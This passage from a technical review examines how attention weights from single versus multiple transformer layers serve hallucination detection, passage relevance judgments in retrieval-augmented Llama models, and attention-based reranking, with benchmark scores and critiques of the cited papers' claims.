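| TriviaQA | 57.1 | 51.1 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| NQ-Open | 63.1 | 55.8 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| SQuAD v2 | 57.5 | 52.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 |
| HaluEval | 65.3 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The best single layer did better than all layers together with a plain sum, but worse with learned coefficients. The paper says that using all layers helped in every case, but its own scores for the plain sum contradict this. The learned method was also trained on labelled examples, so the gap between the two methods isn't purely due to how they combine heads. Still, the reversal means that a single layer can beat the plain sum even when the other layers contain useful information.

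The same may be true of Wang and colleagues' result for BERT, where the last layer beat the mean. But the last layer wasn't the best here. For the plain sum, the first layer was best on three of the four datasets, and the eleventh was best on HaluEval.

Binkowski and colleagues' own method uses a different signal. For each token, it takes the average weight the token receives from itself and later tokens, and subtracts the weight it gives itself. The largest values from each head go into a classifier. On TriviaQA, the best single layer was the last, which scored 78.0, but all layers together scored 87.2. Both classifiers had 512 inputs after compression, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger classifier. The best layer was the 15th on HaluEval, the 21st on NQ-Open and the 30th on SQuAD v2, and it varied between models. Anyone using a single layer would therefore have to search for the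 best one each time.

#### Judging passages at every layer

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, used several layers to judge which retrieved passages a model should attend to. They first sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by which tokens the heads attended to. Most heads (78% in the text, 87.4% in a chart) gave at least three quarters of their attention to the first three and last three tokens. About 6% focused on a few tokens in between. In these middle-focused heads, more attention to relevant passages went with more correct answers, but the other heads showed no such link. Accuracy rose when the researchers moved the middle-focused heads' attention to relevant passages and fell when they moved it to irrelevant ones.

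The system trains additional components to estimate each passage's relevance at every layer. It combines 20% of each new estimate with 80% of the previous running score, and uses the result to adjust the middle-focused heads' attention to that passage. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the exact answer to 55.3% of questions with this system, compared with 35.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on retrieved passages and 50.6% when an ordinary ranking model replaced the layer-by-layer estimates.

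Shi and colleagues then limited how many clearly different scores a passage could have across the layers. Accuracy was 36.4% with one score, 47.2% with three, 51.8% with seven and 55.3% without a limit. This suggests that using scores from several layers helps, but the test always kept the earliest scores, so the one-score result doesn't show how well the best or last layer would do alone. Only 1.7% of cases had more than seven scores, so the increase from 51.8% to 55.3% is hard to attribute to additional scores. It may come from small differences between layers, which the limit also removed. The scores also come from trained components that use hidden states, so they are only indirect evidence about which attention weights to read.

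#### Ranking without the last layers

The last layers may not be needed for ranking passages. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* found that its selected heads were consistently in the middle layers, and that removing the final half of the layers hardly affected the rankings. *HeadRank* stops the model at the deepest layer that contains one of its selected heads. This works because the model doesn't have to write anything to rank passages, so it can skip the layers that would turn the information into words.
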